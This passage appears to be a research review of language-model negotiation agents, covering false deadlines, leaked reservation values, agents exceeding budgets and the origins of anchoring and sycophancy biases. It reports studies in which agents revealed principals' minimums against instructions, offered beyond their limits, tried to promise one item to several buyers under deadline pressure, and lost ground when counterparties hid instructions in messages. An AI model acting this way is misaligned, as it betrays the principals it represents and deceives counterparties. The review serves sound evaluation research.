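In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), profit-seeking buyers renting a computer chip opened with a very low price, mentioned an alternative supplier and said they had to decide that day. In Rubinstein's model, a buyer who really must decide today is impatient and should get a worse price. Claiming urgency makes more sense when the buyer also mentions another supplier, because the claim then becomes a threat to leave. These examples show that profitable strategies can include claims of urgency, but not how much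 those claims add to the low opening and the rival offer.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested an invented deadline separately. Agents negotiated for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and used goods, against a counterparty whose offers followed a fixed program. In one version, the counterparty claimed its offer was about to expire, although its offers kept getting better. In the control version, it made concessions on the same schedule without the claim. The agent's prompt was identical in both, so any consistent difference must come from the counterparty's language.

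Liu ran this comparison in 205 situations with 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agent succeeded if it reached a deal within its principal's limits, or walked away when no such deal was possible, without taking an unauthorised step or revealing confidential information. The average success rate was 38% in the control version and 37% with the false deadline, a difference well within chance. Breaches of the agent's duties rose by one percentage point, which was also not significant.

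No model's success rate changed by more than five points in either direction. Other tactics had larger effects on the benchmark. Success fell by 7 points when the counterparty opened with a very poor offer and conceded slowly, and by 12 when it hid instructions to the agent in its messages.

This is fairly good evidence that a false deadline rarely makes these models break their instructions. It doesn't show whether they pay more, because the success measure ignores the price. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent is offered "$900, but only for the next hour" and accepts, when the seller would have come down to $750 a few rounds later. The agent counts as successful because it stayed below the $1,000 maximum, although the claim cost its principal $150.

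Four of the models also succeeded less than 10% of the time in the control version, so their success rates could not fall much. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, and none was a leading commercial model.

Li and Shi test whether agents give way under pressure, and one test includes a software discount that "expires tonight", but the principal has already told the agent not to sign that night. No published experiment appears to have measured how an invented deadline changes the price a language-model agent agrees to. Liu plans to release the logs of every negotiation, and comparing the agreed prices in the two versions would be a good start.

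### When the agent's own side is in a hurry

An agent can also weaken its position by revealing a true deadline. In Liu's benchmark, an agent that reveals a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness to settle can then get at most half of the surplus that was available above its principal's limit. Depending on the model, agents revealed such facts in 0% to 13% of negotiations. The size of the penalty is an assumption built into the program, and Liu describes the counterparty as harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit what they learn.

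Good negotiators would also look for urgency in the other side. In one part of TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues vary how urgently the simulated counterparty needs a deal, and the agent has to infer that urgency from prices and messages.

Principals can create urgency themselves by writing deadlines into their agents' instructions. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace where agents trade on behalf of individual people, added deadlines and sales or purchase targets to the prompts of five models. The number of deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and the share of agents that met both their targets rose from 7% to 12%.

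Attempts to promise the same item to more than one buyer also increased, from 71 to 107. All five models made more of them, although the prompt did not ask any agent to break the rules. Part of the increase reflects the greater volume of trade, since the rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals. But the share of buyers' completed purchases that involved misconduct by the seller rose from 14% to 19%, and under deadline pressure nearly all of these cases concerned an item the seller had also promised to someone else. Because the targets and deadlines were introduced together, the experiment can't separate the effect of having too little time from that of having a quota to meet.

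## How agents reveal their reservation values

An agent needs to know its principal's limit to decide when to walk away, but if the other side learns that limit, it can use it against the principal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000 if necessary. If the seller's agent learned the $1,000 figure, it could demand more.

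An agent can reveal its reservation value by answering a direct question, sounding eager, writing the value in a listing or an email, or through the pattern of its offers. A rule against mentioning the value does not stop the offers from revealing it.

### Limits given away in words

In Li and Shi's used-car example, the buyer asks for the seller's minimum price and the seller reveals it. Shah and colleagues saw much the same in their house-sale games, where sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini "often" disclosed their $225,000 minimum early in the conversation, against their instructions.

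These leaks probably did not cause most of the low prices in those games. When the agents could exchange only numbers, each model's median price stayed within $500 of its median with conversation. GPT-4o-mini typically sold at its minimum, though Shah and colleagues do not name it among the sellers that disclosed their minimums in conversation. GPT-4.1-nano, which they do name, had the highest median price of the four models. If the buyers were already aiming for $225,000 because of their prompts, they learned little from the leaks.

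In the games without conversation, a seller can reveal its minimum only by offering it. Shah and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini did this early too.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, the benchmark with a scripted counterparty. A prompt printed in the paper tells the agent never to reveal its reservation value in a message. The software can flag messages that contain the number, but it counts these flags separately from the headline rule violations, so a model with none of those violations may still have revealed its value. The check can also depend on matching text, which could miss a seller who reveals a $400 minimum by answering an offer of $200 with "I'd need double that".

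An agent can keep its reservation value secret and still negotiate badly. In one TERMS-Bench game, a GPT-4o-mini seller with a minimum of 30.9 faced a buyer who would have paid up to 51.6. The seller opened at 90, received one counteroffer and ended the talks by saying, "I cannot accept a price below my minimum threshold."

An agent can also reveal something about its reservation value by sounding eager, though less precisely than by naming a price. A buyer who writes that the bicycle is perfect and that no other will do tells the seller that they would be reluctant to walk away. Slips of this kind occurred in at most 13% of any model's negotiations in Liu's benchmark.

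Models may not be good at using such hints, though. TERMS-Bench includes two pairs of scripted counterparty types. Both types in a pair follow the same pricing rules, but one's wording reflects how conciliatory or aggressive it is, while the other's is always neutral. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus when the wording was informative, by roughly 1 to 7 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues removed the counterparty's messages, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each gained 4 points in completed deals. These messages conveyed temperament, not the counterparty's limit, so a negotiator who plainly admits desperation might still get a worse deal.

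Revealing a limit in a listing is worse than revealing it in a private chat because every potential counterparty can read it, including the most capable. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, a December 2025 experiment in which about 70 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. The employees told the agents what prices they hoped for and what they would accept, and the agents wrote the listings and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. An agent in that position has the limit in the same prompt as the facts it is supposed to advertise. An email reply can also reveal the principal's instructions in the quoted text below it.

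A limit leaked in writing can also affect later deals. In one version of TERMS-Bench, a buyer deals with five suppliers over 50 periods, meets each about ten times and carries its estimate of each supplier's limit from one deal to the next. A supplier that leaked its limit in the first deal could get worse prices in the nine or so that follow.

### Working out a limit from offers

Suppose the buyer of the bicycle offers $700, $760, $790 and then $805. The increases are $60, $30 and $15, each half the one before. If the halving continues, the remaining increases of $7.50, $3.75 and so on add up to $15, so the offers approach $820.

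This series follows a simple rule:

next offer = last offer + λ × (limit − last offer)

The concession rate, λ, is the fraction of the remaining gap that the buyer closes each time, here 0.5. A seller who doesn't know λ can still calculate the limit from any three offers in a row:

limit = latest offer + (latest step)² / (previous step − latest step)

After the third offer, this gives 790 + 30² / (60 − 30) = 820, so the seller could calculate this while the buyer was still offering $790. The fourth offer gives 805 + 15² / (30 − 15), which is also 820.

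In the standard time-dependent formula, which Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings published in 1998, concessions depend on the clock instead. For a buyer, it is

offer = opening + (limit − opening) × t^(1/e)

Here t is the fraction of the available time that has passed, and e determines when the concessions come. The table shows a buyer who opens at $700 and has a limit of $1,000.

| Time used | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
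|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| 25% | $719 | $775 | $850 |
| 50% | $775 | $850 | $912 |
| 75% | $869 | $925 | $960 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With e below 1, the buyer holds out and concedes late, a style known as "boulware". With e above 1, the buyer concedes early and is a "conceder". (Shah and colleagues, who quote the formula, attach these two labels the wrong way round.)

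A seller who knows e and the deadline can calculate the buyer's limit from the opening and one later offer. Suppose the buyer opened at $700 and has reached $775 at the halfway point. If e is 0.5, the limit is 700 + 75 / 0.25 = $1,000. If e is 1, the same offer implies a limit of $850, and if e is 2, about $806. A seller who doesn't know e can estimate it from a second later offer. If the buyer had offered $719 a quarter of the way through, the total concession roughly quadrupled when the elapsed time doubled, which happens only if e is about 0.5.

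### When the calculation fails

These formulas find the price that a series of offers is approaching, which may not be the reservation value. The bicycle buyer's maximum is $1,000, so $820 may just be where this buyer plans to stop. A seller can safely conclude from an offer of $805 only that the buyer will pay at least that much.

The calculation is also sensitive to small changes in the offers. If the buyer's third offer is $795 instead of $790, the estimate after three offers jumps from $820 to $844. If the fourth offer is still $805, the estimate drops to $809. People and language models tend to offer round numbers, and rounding alone can cause errors of this size.

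Shah and colleagues object that a formula with one shape parameter can't describe a negotiator who holds firm, then concedes, then holds firm again, so they fitted a different curve to their agents' offers. A seller who fits the standard formula to the middle of such a negotiation will expect further concessions that the buyer won't make.

A more basic problem is that negotiators respond to each other. In the earlier example, where two agents start from 60 and 30 and keep splitting the difference, the buyer offers 30, 37.5 and 39.375. The three-offer formula gives a limit of exactly 40, although buyers in the games of Bianchi and colleagues could pay at least 60. The offers approach 40 because of the two openings, regardless of the buyer's maximum.

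TERMS-Bench includes several of these difficulties on purpose. With each offer, the counterparty closes a fraction of the gap to its limit, and that fraction depends on its hidden urgency and temperament. For medium urgency and neutral temperament, the fraction is 0.26 before any reaction to the agent's own concessions. A first step from $700 to $760 would imply a limit of about $931, compared with $820 if the fraction were 0.5. The counterparty also adds random noise and concedes more slowly to an agent that has recently conceded a lot. An agent that sees the steps shrink may conclude that the limit is near when its own large concessions caused the slowdown.

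In every round, the agents have to state their estimate of the counterparty's limit. On a price scale from 0 to 100, nine of the newer models were off by 11 to 13 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini was off by 22. Judging by what the models earned, the zone of possible agreement was about 25 points wide on average, so a typical error was about half its width.

A negotiator can also fake the pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which the pattern of concessions affected people's beliefs about the other side's reservation value. They also ran an automatic optimiser on GPT-5's prompt, and the resulting prompt recommends small, decreasing concessions, with token ones in later rounds "to signal firmness". A buyer who follows this advice produces a series like the one that ends at $820, whatever the buyer's true maximum is.

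### Agents that go past their own limits

Inferring an agent's reservation value from its offers also assumes that the agent respects that limit. Cosentino and colleagues cite *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which agents acted for both buyer and seller in consumer purchases. The study found large differences between models and lists budget violations and unreasonable deals among the failures.

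A generous budget can hurt the buyer even if the agent never exceeds it. Suppose the bicycle buyer gives the agent access to $1,200, although the shop still sells an equivalent bicycle for $1,000. The reservation value is still $1,000, so the extra $200 should change nothing. An agent that treats the budget as a guide to what the bicycle is worth will pay more, and the seller can learn something about the budget from how easily the agent concedes. A test for this error has to vary the budget without changing the outside option.

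Newer models mostly stay within a limit stated in the prompt. Thirteen models each took part in 1,800 TERMS-Bench negotiations. Seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never offered or accepted a price beyond their reservation value. Gemma 4 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro each did so in one negotiation. The other four did so in 0.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 2.1% (Qwen 3.6 Plus) of negotiations, always when no price was within both sides' limits. They seem to have exceeded their limits to try to reach a deal. Almost none of these offers led to an agreement, because the scripted counterparty never goes past its own limit.

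Agents make more errors in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues added resale values and business costs to the negotiations, a third of GPT-4o-mini's deals were beyond its limit, compared with none of Claude Opus 4.6's. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, tried to accept a deal worse than no trade in 8.9% of negotiations when it was given only its own value. The rate fell to 5.6% when it was also told that a profitable deal was possible, and to zero when both sides were given both limits.

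### What a leak costs

The loss from revealing a reservation value depends on what the counterparty can do with it. If the bicycle seller learns that the buyer will pay up to $1,000, the seller can ask for $990 and refuse to move. A buyer who believes the refusal should accept, and keeps $10 of the surplus instead of the $300 from an equal split. But if the seller ignores the information and still splits the surplus equally, the leak costs the buyer nothing.

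Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling two models progressively more about the scripted counterparty. The table shows the model's average share of the surplus in the version where the counterparty sent no messages, counting failed talks as zero.

| What the model knows about the counterparty | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| The formulas it follows | 61.0% | 16.5% |
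| Also its type of behaviour | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Also its urgency and temperament | 63.6% | 14.5% |
| Also its reservation value | 96.7% | 18.2% |

Knowing all of the counterparty's private information except its reservation value raised GPT-5's share of the surplus by about 8 points. Adding the reservation value raised it by another 33, leaving the counterparty with about 3%. GPT-4o-mini could repeat the counterparty's private values almost perfectly when asked for its beliefs, but its share was no higher than when it knew nothing. It still failed to close about four in ten of the available deals, and took less than a third of the surplus in the rest.

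The GPT-5 result is close to a worst case because the scripted counterparty can accept any price within its limit, however lopsided, and never refuses out of spite or suspicion. GPT-5 also received the number as a fact in its prompt, whereas a real seller who hears "I can't go above $1,000" has to consider that the buyer may be lying.

Knowing a language model's limit doesn't guarantee an advantage against it. In the household-goods games of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the side that knew both limits usually did worse. Erdogan and colleagues also found cases where an informed agent that moved second got less than its uninformed opponent. Their main bargaining experiment helps explain the difference, but both sides know both limits in it, so it doesn't test a one-sided leak.

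In that experiment, copies of the same model bargain over one item for two, four or six messages. The agent sending the last message can only accept or reject, so the agent that starts also makes the final offer. Each condition covers 15 pairs of private values, with both buyer-first and seller-first runs. The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Model and number of messages | What the agents know | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
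|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages | A deal is possible | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages | Both limits | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | Both limits | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Both limits | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With two messages, the starting agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Once GPT-5.1 knew the other side's limit, it asked for nearly everything, and the copy of GPT-5.1 it was negotiating with usually accepted. So the lopsided result in TERMS-Bench is not only due to its scripted opponent. With six messages, the other side could push back and GPT-5.1's advantage shrank, but Grok 4.7 still took most of the surplus when it went first.

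GPT-5.1 also used the final offer more aggressively when it knew both limits. In the six-message games, 17 of 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, and in 13 of those the agent demanded a larger share than in its previous proposal. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, five negotiations reached the last offer, and the agent raised its demand in two of them.

The newest models in the study also split deals more evenly when they could exchange more messages. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal as 4 × (seller's share) × (buyer's share), so an equal split scores 1. With both limits known, the average score for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. If every deal were the same, that would mean a change from a 94–6 split to a 64–36 split. GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.06 to 0.83, which would mean a change from about 98–2 to 71–29.

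Disclosure can also make agreement more likely. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents agreed in 70% of negotiations when they knew only that a deal was possible, and in 93% when they knew both limits. But the average score of the completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A principal who badly needs a deal might accept that tradeoff, especially if their agent makes the final offer.

Cosentino and colleagues tested a milder leak in their car-sale experiment. They gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities, but not its reservation value or exact weights. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A utility of 0 is the agent's walk-away point, and 1 is its ideal contract.

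| Who sees the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the *buyer* did better. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors. Buyers gained almost nothing from learning the seller's priorities.

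The agents understood what they had read. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers had identified the seller's main priorities in their written reasoning with better than 70% accuracy. But when making offers, sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, and informed sellers got especially little of what they wanted most in return. They used the list of the buyer's priorities to please the buyer, when they could have used it to decide which concessions to trade for something of their own.

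Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to an efficient exchange.

However, these agents ran on an older model, Qwen3-235B, and a ranking is less useful than an exact value. Erdogan and colleagues compared the two in a game where two agents swap two kinds of resources. In markets where one agent had more room to gain at the other's expense, leaked exact values raised that agent's gain for GPT-6 Sol by 11.1% of the maximum total. The other agent's gain fell by 22.5%, so their combined gain fell. Claude Sonnet 5 used the same information to find better swaps, and both sides gained.

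Both sides can also lose when everyone knows everyone's limit. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submitted one price and could not revise it. When agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade. When they knew the exact limits, the figure fell to 64.1% because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many pairs that could have traded profitably did not.

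## Where the biases come from

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. Pretraining on a large body of mostly human-written text produces a base model, which can continue a haggling dialogue but does not reliably follow requests. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning) and usually also on people's judgements of which of two answers is better (preference tuning). The negotiators described so far run on tuned models, so their biases could come from pretraining or fine-tuning.

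There are four main explanations for why a high first offer, say, would move a buyer's agent.

| Explanation | Why the buyer moves | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Buyers in the training text drift towards asking prices | Base models already show the effect, and models with the same pretraining resemble each other |
| Instruction and preference tuning | Tuning rewards answers that build on whatever the prompt contains | The effect appears or grows with tuning, and depends on the tuning data |
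| Helping whoever is speaking | The seller is the one talking, so the agent tries to satisfy the seller | A number has more pull when the counterparty says it than when it appears in a neutral source |
| Reasonable inference | A high price suggests a high cost or good quality | The effect disappears when the buyer knows the number is random |

These explanations overlap. A model probably learns to help the speaker during tuning, so evidence of that habit is also evidence that tuning contributes to the biases. Imitation and inference are hard to separate too. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that cognitive biases are pervasive in language and that people often rely on them successfully. A model could have learned from human haggling to move towards a high asking price, which is often sensible, and might then do so even when the price carries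 no information.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Early evidence pointed to tuning as a source of the biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned versions on three biases, including the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes. In one version of the test, the model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, it chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Both probabilities are four times higher in the second version, so under standard theory the choice should stay the same. The bias score is how much the share of $3,000 choices rises from the first version to the second.

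GPT-3 had a bias score of 0.00 as a base model. A tuned successor scored 0.24, and a later version that also had preference tuning scored 0.67. Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. The other two biases also mostly grew. These were belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the decoy effect, in which an inferior third option changes the choice between the other two.

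A base model may score low on a bias test because it isn't answering the question, so a low score does not show that it is unbiased. In the decoy test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. When the researchers first showed the base version of Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. Other base models' scores stayed low. Tuning may therefore partly reveal biases that pretraining already created, but *Instructed to Bias* did not settle where they come from. It also did not test anchoring or gain and loss framing.

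### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the two stages. They used two base models whose tuning data are public. The developers of OLMo-7B had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of dialogues between users and an assistant. T5-11B had a tuned version that used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The experiment had four steps:

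1. They tuned each base model on its own dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new parameters. Any differences among the three results are noise.
2. They swapped the datasets, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. This made twelve tuned models in total.
3. They scored each model on 32 biases, from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. In the anchoring test, the model chose what percentage of a resource to allocate, with or without first being asked whether it intended to allocate more than, for example, 74%.
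4. They treated each model's scores as coordinates and checked whether models were closer together when they shared a base model or when they shared tuning data.

The base model mattered more than the tuning data. When the researchers grouped models by base model, the average distance within groups was 11% smaller than between groups. When they grouped them by tuning data, it was 4% smaller, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar for six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, with differences of 10% and 1%. Still, 11% is a modest difference, and models with the same base often had quite different biases.

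The results for individual biases are more useful for understanding negotiators. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within 0.088 of zero as no bias. By that standard, T5 showed anchoring whichever of the two datasets it was tuned on, while OLMo showed none with either. Framing also varied with the base model, but loss aversion varied with the tuning data, so the biases do not all have the same source. *CogBias* (2026) makes a similar distinction by sorting biases into four families and attributing one of them to training dynamics such as preference tuning.

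The seed also had a large effect on anchoring. The three T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01, so a test of a single tuned model could find clear anchoring or none, depending on the seed.

Framing looks more stable, since all six OLMo models scored higher than all six T5 models. But among the original developers' tuned models, T5 scored higher than OLMo, at 0.44 to 0.35. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. More extensive tuning may therefore have a larger influence than their experiment suggests.

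OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so a difference between them need not come from their training text. The experiment used only instruction data, so it does not test preference tuning, the more likely source of a tendency to please people.

### Biases that appear with chatbot training

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) provide evidence for the other side in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave models and people moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. On everyday dilemmas, the wording moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

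To find the source of the two biases, researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The kind of tuning seems to matter, since further training on human choices did not produce the biases in Centaur. The tendency to say "no" probably did not come from imitating people either, because people did not share it.

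However, this comparison covers one model family and two moral biases, and Cheung and colleagues describe it as "some evidence" that chatbot tuning causes these biases. They also studied what changes when a base model becomes a chatbot, whereas the swapping experiment by Itzhak and colleagues tested why tuned models differ from each other. Tuning could bring biases out while pretraining influences which ones appear.

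Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and tuned versions of five models. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" or a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had chosen the wrong answer. The table shows how often a cue made a model switch from the right answer to the wrong one the cue pointed to.

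| Model family | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A switch counts only if the model got the question right without the cue, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly without it had fewer chances to switch. This difference is unlikely to explain gaps of 25-fold or more in the first four families.

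Qwen is the exception. Its developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be part of the reason, although they could not test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up an assistant's behavior before any tuning.

Pretraining can also influence preference tuning, because developers often score answers at this stage with a reward model that is itself built from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama leaned more towards words about agency, while those built on Gemma leaned more towards words about communion, or connection with others. Training on more human preferences narrowed the gap but did not close it.

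### Anchoring inside the network

Base models resisted most of those cues, but irrelevant numbers can still sway them. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of X's. The model then chose among nine numerical answers. The table shows how far its average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of options.

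| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% |

Reasonable inference cannot explain these shifts, just as it cannot explain the wheel-of-fortune result. Sycophancy is also an unlikely cause, because nobody in the prompt proposes the number as an answer. Pretraining alone produced some anchoring in both model families, and tuning changed the size of the effect and made it less consistent. The share of questions on which both numbers shifted the answer in the expected direction fell from 93% to 66% for Qwen and from 85% to 58% for Llama.

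Pretraining could produce anchoring even if the model never learned to imitate anchoring in people. Numbers that appear close together in ordinary text are often related, so a model that predicts text well might learn to give numbers close to those it has just read. The experiment cannot distinguish this from imitation of human judgement.

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the connections inside the network that carry the effect. They ran the model on the control prompt, left a selected set of connections unchanged, and replaced the activity in the rest with activity from the anchored prompt. If the answer stays close to the control answer, the selected connections carry most of the anchor's influence.

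About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for low and high numbers. Base and tuned versions of a model also shared about two thirds of their top 5%. But a set that worked in one version did not always work in the other. For low numbers in the base version of Qwen, the model's own top 5% recovered 92% of the effect, while the set chosen from the tuned version recovered 29%. Tuning therefore seems to modify a mechanism that already exists, at least in these two families.

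The important connections were mostly in the middle and later layers of the network in Qwen, but earlier in Llama. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the model only before the middle layers, and found no sign of a higher-level change in meaning after that. This suggests that the model reacts to the number itself rather than working out reasons why it might be right, which is what people do according to the selective-accessibility account.

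*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) estimates how much each part of the prompt contributes to the probability of an answer. Anchors often shifted the answers, but the anchor's estimated contribution did not always match the direction of the shift. A high estimated contribution from the seller's first offer would therefore be weak evidence that the offer had raised the buyer's price.

### Yielding to the counterparty

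Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy or its task. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes it as one reason agents concede early and accept the other side's framing. The paper cites research that traces sycophancy partly to preference data, in which people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

The structure of a negotiation could make this worse. An assistant normally receives messages from the person it is supposed to help, but a negotiator may hear from its principal only at the start and receive every later message from the counterparty. Li and Shi note that an agent can keep all of its principal's secrets and still concede on price under pressure. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) extends the idea of sycophancy to debates between agents, where one may abandon a correct answer to agree with another.

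Several of the bargaining results fit this explanation. GPT-4 offered more to opponents who begged, and the car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study used information about the buyer's priorities to please the buyer. But making concessions is also part of negotiating, and an agent may give way simply to reach a deal.

Sycophancy alone does not explain why the side that opens high should win in self-play, because both copies of the model have the same habit and each should yield to the other. One side gains only if something makes it firmer, such as the instruction that Takenami and colleagues gave their sellers to exploit anchoring. A better test than self-play would present the same price to a buyer either as the seller's demand or in a neutral document that is equally informative about the seller's cost. If the demand influenced the buyer more, a tendency to help the speaker would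 be the more likely explanation. None of the bargaining experiments described so far makes this comparison.

Sycophancy and attachment to one's own earlier offers also seem to be separate faults. Gupta and colleagues measured the difference between a model's average internal state when it gave in to a cue, such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer of its own, and when it resisted. They then subtracted this difference while the model answered, which corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues had caused. A random change of the same size corrected under 5%. The differences for user suggestions and fake earlier answers were not the same, and in Llama they pointed in partly opposite directions. Training a buyer to resist the seller's price might therefore not reduce its attachment to its own opening offer.

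### From single questions to negotiations

Most of this evidence comes from single questions, and there are good reasons to doubt that it transfers directly to bargaining. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the closest comparison of base and tuned models in a bargaining setting. It used 120 pairs of models to predict more than 10,000 decisions people had made in games, such as whether to accept an offer.

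Base models predicted people's behavior better than tuned models in 75 of 79 comparisons for a bargaining game based on Rubinstein's model, and in 25 of 26 for price negotiations. The advantage remained when both versions of a model were given the same prompt format. But tuned models predicted better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer games, before the players had any shared history. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning moves models towards how people should behave and away from how they actually behave once they start reciprocating and retaliating.

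This supports the idea that base models learn a lot about human bargaining from text. It does not show that they would bargain like people, since a model can predict that a person will reject an offer and still accept it when bargaining itself. More importantly for the single-question studies, the comparison between base and tuned models reversed as the interaction went on.

The earlier finding that models become more confident in an answer they can see they gave also calls for caution. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted a similar rise over five turns of conversation, but confidence fell by about three percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not change significantly for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

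The answer format matters as well. Gupta and colleagues and Owusu and colleagues both made models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, whereas a negotiator usually writes much more before it commits to a price. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon, 2026) found that sycophancy in reasoning models builds up gradually as they write and is not fixed by the prompt. Reasoning might also help an agent catch an error, since QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 in the experiment by Takenami and colleagues.

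The single-question studies are therefore good evidence that irrelevant numbers can move a model's answers and that pretraining alone can cause this. They are weak evidence of how much money a buyer would lose, because later offers could either add to the initial shift or correct it.

No published study appears to have combined different random seeds with swapped tuning data to trace the source of a bias in negotiation. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) varied the seed but did not swap tuning data to separate its influence from that of pretraining. In one of its training conditions, the share that models claimed in a negotiation fell for a Llama 3.1 model with all three seeds, and for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. These changes were much smaller than the changes in how often the models stated a need. The result shows that tuning can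 make an agent ask for less, but it does not concern anchoring.

A direct test could use the twelve models of Itzhak and colleagues as buyers in the random-opening experiment outlined earlier. If the opening price's effect on the first counteroffer varied with the base model, that would suggest the bias comes from pretraining, and if it varied with the tuning dataset, that would suggest it comes from tuning. The main obstacle is that these models are small and old, and may bargain too poorly for the results to mean much. Itzhak and colleagues also report that good models with public training data and methods are hard to find.

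## Warnings, pricing rules and training to keep secrets

The easiest way to protect an agent from a known bias is to warn it in the prompt. A bigger change is to let a separate program set the prices, or to leave the principal's limit out of the prompt. Further training changes the model itself.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

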